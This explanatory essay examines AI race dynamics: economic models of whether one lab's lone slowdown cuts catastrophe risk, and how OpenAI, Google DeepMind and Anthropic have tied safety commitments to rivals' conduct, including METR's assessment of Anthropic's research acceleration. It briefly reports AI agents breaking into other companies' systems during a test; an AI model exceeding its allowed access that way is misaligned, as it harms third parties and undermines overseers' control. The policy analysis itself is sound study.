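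It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may well be better, but the check didn't include them. Small changes of wording also altered Qwen's play even though the rules stayed the same. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether any of these models is "safe" in general, and they can't replace evidence about human executives.

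### How real companies differ from the models

Most of these races end when somebody wins. AI companies instead release one model after another, and several of them sell similar products at once. A company that falls behind this spring may lead again by autumn, so it has less reason to risk everything on a single release. But repeated releases also mean that companies keep taking risks, with no point after which the danger is over.

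Models in which the loser of the race can also cause a disaster are more realistic, because a developer's AI can do harm before anyone has won. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into other companies' systems during a test. The risk is also higher in these models than in the simplest ones, where only the winner can cause a disaster.

In the models, every precaution also slows a developer down, so the results apply only to Dafoe's residual, the precautions that don't help a developer compete. If those precautions cause little delay, a rival gains little by skipping them, and a small lead is enough to remove the temptation to do so. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a small delay has the same effect as a high μ.

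A company's goals can also shift because many people influence them. Its engineers may want more testing and its investors an earlier launch, while customers and courts can punish it for accidents. Companies can talk to each other and to governments, which the people in the experiment could not do. Repeated contact gives them chances to build trust, but it also lets them use a rival's first careless release as an excuse for their own.

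Finally, the players in these games know how much risk each choice carries, at least as a probability, but developers don't. Polborn recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said he would stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculations came out slightly lower, and the project went ahead. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists were using the right model. A later hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly treated one of the ingredients as almost inert. An AI company that believes its lead gives it room for a 1% risk could misjudge that risk in the same way, and it would have less time to discover the error if a rival were close behind.

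## How much risk does one developer remove by slowing down alone?

A developer that doubts its own risk estimates could slow down whatever its rivals do, but company leaders have mostly talked about slowing down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Without one, the risk a developer could remove by slowing down depends on its share of the danger and on how its rivals respond. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 give different answers.

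### Three labs and one shared risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. If every lab puts 50% of its total computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan assumes these figures rather than estimating them.

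Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Each month of research removes about 8% of the hazard at every later stage. But a slower lab also spends more months holding dangerous systems. At racing speed, the benefit from research is about four times as large as the harm from added exposure, so slowing down reduces the risk. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even a rule that bound every lab would not slow them.

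Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, *H*, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to *H* = 1.39. At racing speed, if all three labs arrived later together, each month of delay would lower *H* by about 0.083. Gan writes this as 8.3% a month and calls it the value of a month, *V*. One month's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

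The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Arriving first helps but does not guarantee winning, because customers can switch to a later model. With Gan's numbers, a lab that is one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

### Why a racing lab refuses to wait

A lab's expected payoff is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, multiplied by what the lab is then worth and discounted for the time it has to wait. The formula for its choice uses these symbols:

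- *N* is the number of labs, here 3.
- *r* is the discount rate, here 0.25% a month.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, and κ is 0.075.
- *B* is what each lab is worth without the prize.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The prize is worth 3*B*, so π = 3*B* / (3*B* + 3*B*) = 0.5.

Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month later.

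1. Its own systems cause a third of the total hazard, so its delay cuts the total by *V*/*N*.
2. Waiting a month costs it *r*, or 0.25% of its payoff.
3. Its chance of winning falls by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*), or 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3*B*, that is a loss of 0.05*B* from an expected 2*B*, or 2.5%. In symbols, the loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

The lab accepts the delay only if the benefit in step 1 is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

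*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

Of the 0.75%, 0.25% comes from ordinary impatience and 0.50% from the lab ignoring the two thirds of the benefit that go to its rivals. The other 7.5% comes from the prize.

A common rule delays all three labs equally, so no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs jointly count the whole reduction in hazard. They accept a month's delay if *V* ≥ *r*, where *r* is 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety to accept a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

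The value of a month falls as the labs slow down, so they stop slowing when it reaches the level they demand. Gan finds these outcomes:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
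| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose the value of κ that makes 50% the labs' best choice, so the first row shows what would follow if real labs raced this hard, but it is not evidence that they would.

How much of the gap between racing and the common rule the prize explains depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize's reward for speed first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each lab first had to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33% with the prize still in place, and removing the prize's reward after that would account for only 39% of the gap. The prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so a policy that weakened either one would reduce the risk substantially.

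Spending and risk also depend on how much a lead helps. If it helped half as much, the labs would spend 8% on capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it helped twice as much, they would spend the maximum of 95% and the risk would be 81%. Adding labs also increases spending. Two labs would spend 11%, with a 53% risk, while four would spend the maximum.

This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that dividing an industry among more firms is dangerous, but disagrees with Polborn's model, in which two developers were the worst case. In Gan's comparison, adding labs does not change the total hazard at any given research share. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, each lab may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

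### What happens when one lab slows down

Suppose one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level of 0.06%, which almost amounts to stopping. Its two rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint gives similar proportions:

| Research share of the restrained lab | Risk if one lab does this | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
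|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

All three labs cutting research to 10% would reduce the risk more than one lab nearly stopping.

Most of the 18-point drop comes directly from the restrained lab. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, Gan's formula would give a risk of about 61%. The lab would have reduced the hazard by a third as much as a common rule does, but the probability of catastrophe by only a fifth as much, because either rival could still cause the catastrophe the lab had avoided, as in the earlier example of five developers.

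The remaining four points come from the rivals slowing down. With one lab nearly out of the contest, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to almost a half. A further lead then adds proportionally less to what the rival already expects, so the safety benefit it requires to accept a month's delay falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%. This, rather than greater worry about the danger, is why the rivals slow down.

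With a smaller prize, rivals may speed up instead. When all labs are nearly level, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B* and speed up if it is worth less. For three labs the threshold is three times *B*, the value Gan assumed, so rivals would barely respond if one lab slowed down very slightly.

The same formula shows what restraint would cost the lab. These payoffs follow from Gan's numbers and are in multiples of *B*:

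| | Payoff to a lab that holds back | Payoff to a lab that races |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 0.48 |
| One holds back, and two race at 35% | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| Two hold back, and one races at 50% | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| All three hold back | 1.59 | – |

A lab that slows down alone makes everyone safer but ends up worse off, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, so a voluntary promise about speed would not last in the model. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, under which companies accept safety audits but no limit on how fast they develop AI.

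### Better safety methods and shared research

Better safety methods would reduce risk without requiring any lab to slow down, but labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. If each month of safety research taught 25% more, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. Racing labs would then raise their research share from 50% to 61%, bringing the risk back up to 66%. In this and two other cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. In Polborn's example, this risk compensation cancelled all of it.

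Devoting more computing to safety also helps only partly. When racing labs each use 25% of their computing for safety, they put all the rest into capability research rather than serving customers. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% when labs make the same safety effort under a common rule on speed.

More surprisingly, if every lab had to publish all its capability findings immediately, the labs in the model would slow to the same 0.06% that a common rule would set, without anyone limiting their speed. They would advance together, because research by any lab would improve everyone's systems equally. No lab could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each lab's work would also raise the hazard of the single shared frontier, and the lab would weigh all of that added hazard against all the time its work saved.

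AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses similar reasoning for a narrower proposal. The group, which forecasts AI development, suggests requiring companies to use some of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. A company that secretly used this computing power for capability research would bear all the downsides itself but share the benefit with every competitor.

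Real open releases are far from Gan's ideal case. They usually come after a delay, during which the publisher keeps its lead. With Gan's value of κ, even a three-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 25%. Companies also keep much of their research private, and others cannot learn everything about how a model was made from its published weights. Because foreign companies can use whatever is published, AI Futures Project thinks it less desirable for the United States to open all its AI research alone than as part of an international agreement.

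The result also leaves out deliberate misuse, because Gan considers only the danger from misalignment. Publishing every finding could slow the labs but also help someone build a weapon. Complete sharing is therefore more useful as an explanation of why labs race than as a policy to adopt in full.

### If the danger is lower

AI Futures Project offered the 75%, the 18 months and the three companies "for the sake of example". Gan treats the 75% as the upper end of a range and recalculates the main results for 25%. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though, unlike his model, they do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

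| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when three labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Safety benefit a racing lab demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same, as a multiple of the common rule's 0.25% | 33 | 6.9 |
| Share of the gap due to the prize (average of both orders) | 65% | 44% |

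At 25%, racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. More of the gap now arises because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard than because of the prize. If one lab slowed to the common-rule level while its rivals stayed at 50%, total risk would be about 18% under the formula. The lone slowdown would therefore achieve roughly 31% of the common rule's benefit, so the conclusion about lone restraint does not depend much on the extreme scenario.

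Below about 12%, the contest can no longer explain racing at 50% in the model, because impatience and the harm to rivals that labs don't count would by themselves make labs go faster than that. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than 13 months, since each month of exposure is then more dangerous and waiting is less attractive. Gan finds that labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff would race at the maximum if the contest kept its original strength.

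The common rule in these comparisons is also an extreme policy. It would hold capability research close to zero for nearly six years, and it maximises the labs' combined payoff, which counts neither the public's losses in a catastrophe nor the benefits people would miss by waiting. The version with at most 12 months' delay is closer to what a government might try. It lowers the risk to 47%. One lab nearly stopping lowers the risk to 57%, which achieves more than half of the reduction from this modest rule.

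Other simplifications could change the answer in either direction. The labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, which removes one practical reason to shift computing away from research. They also cannot choose how much to spend on safety, and the model leaves out any danger after the period ends. Perhaps most important, each lab picks one research share at the start and keeps it, so it cannot wait to see whether a rival slows down before doing the same.

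### Restraint between two firms that can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can see how capable each other's systems are. Safety, which could mean alignment research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the capability of the leading firm's systems stays at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the hazard rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

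A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does, with α larger than β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, it grows at only *g*(α − β), but neither firm faces any risk.

Start with the two firms level with each other and with safety. For every dollar of current profit, keeping pace forever is worth

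*P* = 1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)],

where *r* is again the discount rate. This is the usual formula for the present value of an income that grows steadily. Racing forever is worth

*R* = 1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ].

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. It works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect later profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

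*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Joint pacing is better for the firms if the hazard it avoids is at least as large as this lost growth. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, so the threshold is 0.5. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm's value is 0.40 under pacing and about 0.34 under racing.

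### Three levels of risk

This condition compares two joint outcomes, but each firm controls only its own behaviour, so racing can remain an equilibrium even if both firms would prefer that both pace. A firm that slows down against a rival that always races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. It cannot subtract β from this loss, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. It therefore has no reason to stop racing while λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α, which equals 1 in the example.

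Pacing is an equilibrium under the same condition that makes it better than racing, provided the firms can see each other's progress at once. A firm can always secure *R* by racing, so it would not pace for less. If pacing is worth at least *R*, the expectation that a breach will start a race can keep both firms to the slower speed. The two thresholds divide the possibilities as follows:

| Effective hazard | Range in the example | Equilibrium |
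|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From there to (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

When the hazard is low, the firms race because both prefer to. They prefer it even if the danger to the public is large, because they count a disaster only as the end of their profits.

The middle range is an assurance game. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, if the rival never stops racing, a leading firm earns 0.345 for each dollar of current profit by racing and 0.340 by slowing down while the rival catches up. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing. If the rival would instead join the leader at the safety line, the leader earns more by slowing down.

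In this range, a developer that slows down alone therefore removes either almost all of the risk or almost none of it. Only the more capable system creates risk, so a leader that slows while its rival races makes the world safer only until the rival catches up. A firm that is already behind removes no risk by slowing. But if a leader's restraint persuades its rival to stop at the safety line too, the risk disappears without government enforcement.

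If capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, firms keep racing even if they would have paced themselves from an earlier start. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed in the meantime.

In this model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it raises the speed at which firms can develop with no danger, so they give up less by staying at that speed. This is compatible with Gan's finding that better safety methods speed up the race, because safety progress in Gan's model instead makes fast development less dangerous.

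### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible, and starts to create profit and risk, only when it is deployed. A firm that breaks an understanding to limit its pace can therefore race unseen for a time *L* and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Even if its rival starts racing at full speed as soon as it finds out, the lead never closes while both firms keep that speed.

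The numbers from the example show the effect. Suppose the hazard above the safety line is a constant 0.9. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.400. Racing in secret is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time, but 0.410 if the lag is 1. The break-even lag is about 0.6, and beyond that point, fear of the rival's response no longer holds the agreement together. (The units of time are arbitrary, so this does not translate into months.)

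Hidden capabilities matter most at intermediate hazards. Whatever the lag, firms cannot sustain pacing at low hazards and can sustain it once the effective hazard reaches (1 − *g*)α. In between, firms can gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, and give the evaluation group METR as an example.

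In the earlier race models, developers chose their safety level only once, and learning that a rival was close could make them less careful. When developers can keep adjusting their safety level, information about rivals also lets them reward restraint and respond to cheating.

Openness can still backfire if firms do not trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. If the danger is high enough, a rational firm that learns its rival has stopped will stop too, so one firm can end the race by stopping first. But each would rather stop second. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, which can undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped on an agreed date.

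In one illustration, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. When it takes less than 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile and two rational firms will very probably stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help. Firms can cooperate with so little trust because the hazard in the example is very high.

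### Why the two models disagree

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's September model have more in common than their main results suggest. In both, firms can want joint restraint for profit alone, and each firm gains from a lead its rivals have not noticed. Gan points out that even under a common rule, a lab that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning.

Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model lead to different conclusions about whether restraint can last without enforcement, mainly because they differ in what firms can do after a rival moves. In Gan's model, labs commit to one speed for the whole period. A lab that races while the others hold back gains an advantage and faces no response, so only an outside rule or complete sharing can stop it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a competitor will soon race too, which can make abandoning restraint unprofitable.

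The models also differ in the source of the danger. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own share of the hazard, so one lab's restraint always removes some of it, even if nobody follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable system creates all of the hazard, so the value of restraint depends almost entirely on the other firm. Their model also assumes that both firms know a perfectly safe speed, which gives them an obvious limit. Real developers would have to agree on that limit, and might disagree in good faith about whether a rival had exceeded it. If each side answered any apparent breach by racing forever, a false alarm could do as much damage as real cheating.

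Neither model establishes how companies would behave, since Gan's numbers come from an assumed scenario and Fudenberg and Koh do not fit their model to any real company. But the models suggest when each result is likely to apply. If a lab slowed down and its rivals could not confirm it until the next model release, they would be deciding with almost no knowledge of its slowdown, much as Gan's labs do, and slowing down would probably reduce only the risk the lab itself had been creating. A lab that wanted its rivals to slow down too would need to let them verify its slowdown early enough to change their plans, and would need a way to verify theirs.

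## Have AI companies changed their safety practice because of rivals?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each say in their safety policies that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. These policies, called safety frameworks, set out which safeguards a company promises for which dangerous capabilities. A clause that permits weaker safeguards doesn't show that a company has weakened them. In each case below, it matters whether anyone has shown that a rival caused the change, whether the company admits it, or whether outsiders infer it from the timing.

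### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys one. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

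1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

To see the reasoning behind the clause, suppose a filter blocks 1,000 dangerous requests a month, but 950 of the people who made them get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. The filter then prevents only 50 cases, and OpenAI may find it hard to justify keeping it.

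The third and fourth conditions are weaker than they look. If three companies each add a little risk, each can call its own share insignificant. Suppose also that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks while a reckless rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be much more protective than the rival. The least careful developer would then determine how far everyone else could lower their safeguards, which is a milder version of what happens in Polborn's model. The duty to announce the change is probably the best protection, because outsiders would know exactly what had caused the change and could object.

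OpenAI therefore admits that a rival could lead it to lower its safeguards, but the clause is not evidence that this has happened. The framework containing the clause is still in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, calls it the foundation of the company's approach.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It presented its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It also said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it has no comparable list of conditions.

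### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic started with a stricter policy. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. This commitment initially applied regardless of what rivals did, but a footnote added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

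Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

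Anthropic also gave this reason to the press. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the clearest case of a frontier developer admitting that competition changed a safety commitment.

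In the same passage as this admission, however, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew its promise before any known case in which keeping it would have meant stopping while a reckless rival went ahead.

The remaining part of the promise is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

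| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
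| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row isn't in Anthropic's table. I added it because it covers the case the other three leave out, which is the one the argument about racing is about. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of four rivals independently had a 90% chance of being able to make a strong safety case, the chance that all four could would be only about 66%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they could, so doubt about a rival's safeguards counts against delay.

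One defence of the new policy is that conditional promises can work better than unconditional ones. If developers are playing an assurance game, Anthropic helps by telling its rivals that it will match their care. A modest promise that it keeps might also be worth more than an unconditional one that it would abandon under pressure. Version 3.0 also introduced regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, some of which are reviewed by outsiders. But a promise to pause even if others did not would have been most useful when rivals were careless, and the new conditions remove it then.

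Anthropic softened the change a little in April 2026, with wording that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It described the April revisions as mostly clarifications. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the wording, but an outsider could almost never prove that the company had failed to consider a pause.

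Earlier revisions had also relaxed particular requirements, though Anthropic's stated reasons did not involve rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, to give teams more time to improve their methods. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model had little effect on the dangers the standard addressed. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The timing alone does not show whether Anthropic changed the rule to meet a launch date, or whether a rival influenced that date.

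### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its latest models, compared with months previously. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient.

Automation and competition may both have shortened testing. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower expert-led tests. Automation can make a short test as informative as a longer one was before. But a race would also produce more frequent improvements, and a company can cut testing time by more than automation justifies. Insiders alleged that competition was responsible, and nobody has published a comparison that would settle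 the question.

Several companies also released models that year without the usual safety report:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. It said that the first release had been experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The next day, the company said it would go on publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".
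- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July and published a report in late August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission.

None of these companies blamed its rivals. Google and OpenAI relied on labels they apply themselves, "experimental" and "not frontier". The xAI case fits the theory that a developer trying to catch up takes less care, but it would also fit a young company that hadn't yet organised its reporting. A late report doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests, though it does prevent outsiders from checking them before people start using the model.

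By 2026 the quality of the reports had become an issue too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR didn't attribute these faults in the analysis to haste or competition.

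### Models held back and training paused

Companies have also delayed releases for safety while rivals were close. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, after which holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race. Anthropic made Claude widely available the following March. The delay probably lost Anthropic an early lead with the public.

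In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, noting that it could not take the weights back after publishing them. It released the model on 5 August, about three and a half weeks after announcing the delay. Chinese companies were releasing strong open-weight models at the time, so the delay went against OpenAI's competitive interest.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades, and chose not to release it to the public, Axios reported. OpenAI had a model with comparable hacking skills the same month, so Anthropic held back without a comfortable lead. Simple race models predict that a company in that position would not hold back. But withholding a model can also help a company commercially. The company could still use the model in its own research and sell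 access to selected customers, and competitors would find the model harder to copy.

OpenAI's training pause in July 2026 followed the breach by its own agents, which Altman called the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Axios does not report how long the pause lasted or what it cost. In the worked example earlier, each week of delay to a new model costs about $58 million, so a two-day pause would be a minor expense, while a two-month pause would cost roughly half a billion dollars. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, at least when its own systems have just attacked someone. Pausing after an accident is different from deciding to hold back before one.

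Anthropic's claims of sacrifice are broader. Amodei writes that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The claim of sacrifice is hard to assess without dates and amounts, and Amodei has the most interest in its being believed. One recent step is easier to verify. Anthropic committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. This takes staff time and reduces secrecy, but unlike a pause it needn't slow the company's research.

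### How fast Anthropic was moving

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that Amodei's company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and checkable answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

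METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models as well as public ones. This was important because someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change in speed, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

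The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
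| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure may be 1.4 because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. Anthropic's models also increasingly score near the maximum on the company's own tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that gains on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

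METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, other factors alone would have raised it by about 20%.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were "commercially sensitive" and that publishing them risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster" (Associated Press, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, carried by KSL). Anthropic thus admits that having rivals limits what it discloses about risk. Commercial and safety motives would both lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how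 much each contributed. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

The finding is awkward for Amodei, but it doesn't show that he broke a promise. He had asked the whole industry to slow down, and most of the year that METR measured came before his essay. A faster pace also doesn't prove that a company has become less careful, since its safety research could have sped up too. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped show whether Anthropic had become less careful. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

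### A threshold that is hard to pin down

Anthropic's policy defines a highly capable model partly by the pace of research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to plausibly help double the rate of progress, with the trend pointing to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

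In July 2026 Anthropic revised this definition so that steady progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that AI might only be making up for a slowdown from other causes, which would give less reason to expect acceleration. This is a fair point about what the company wants to detect, but the company also has an interest in a definition that takes longer to meet. Nothing in the document links the revision to rivals.

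The following month, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

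METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supported Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but also found that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR's main estimate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is not enough on its own to establish this.

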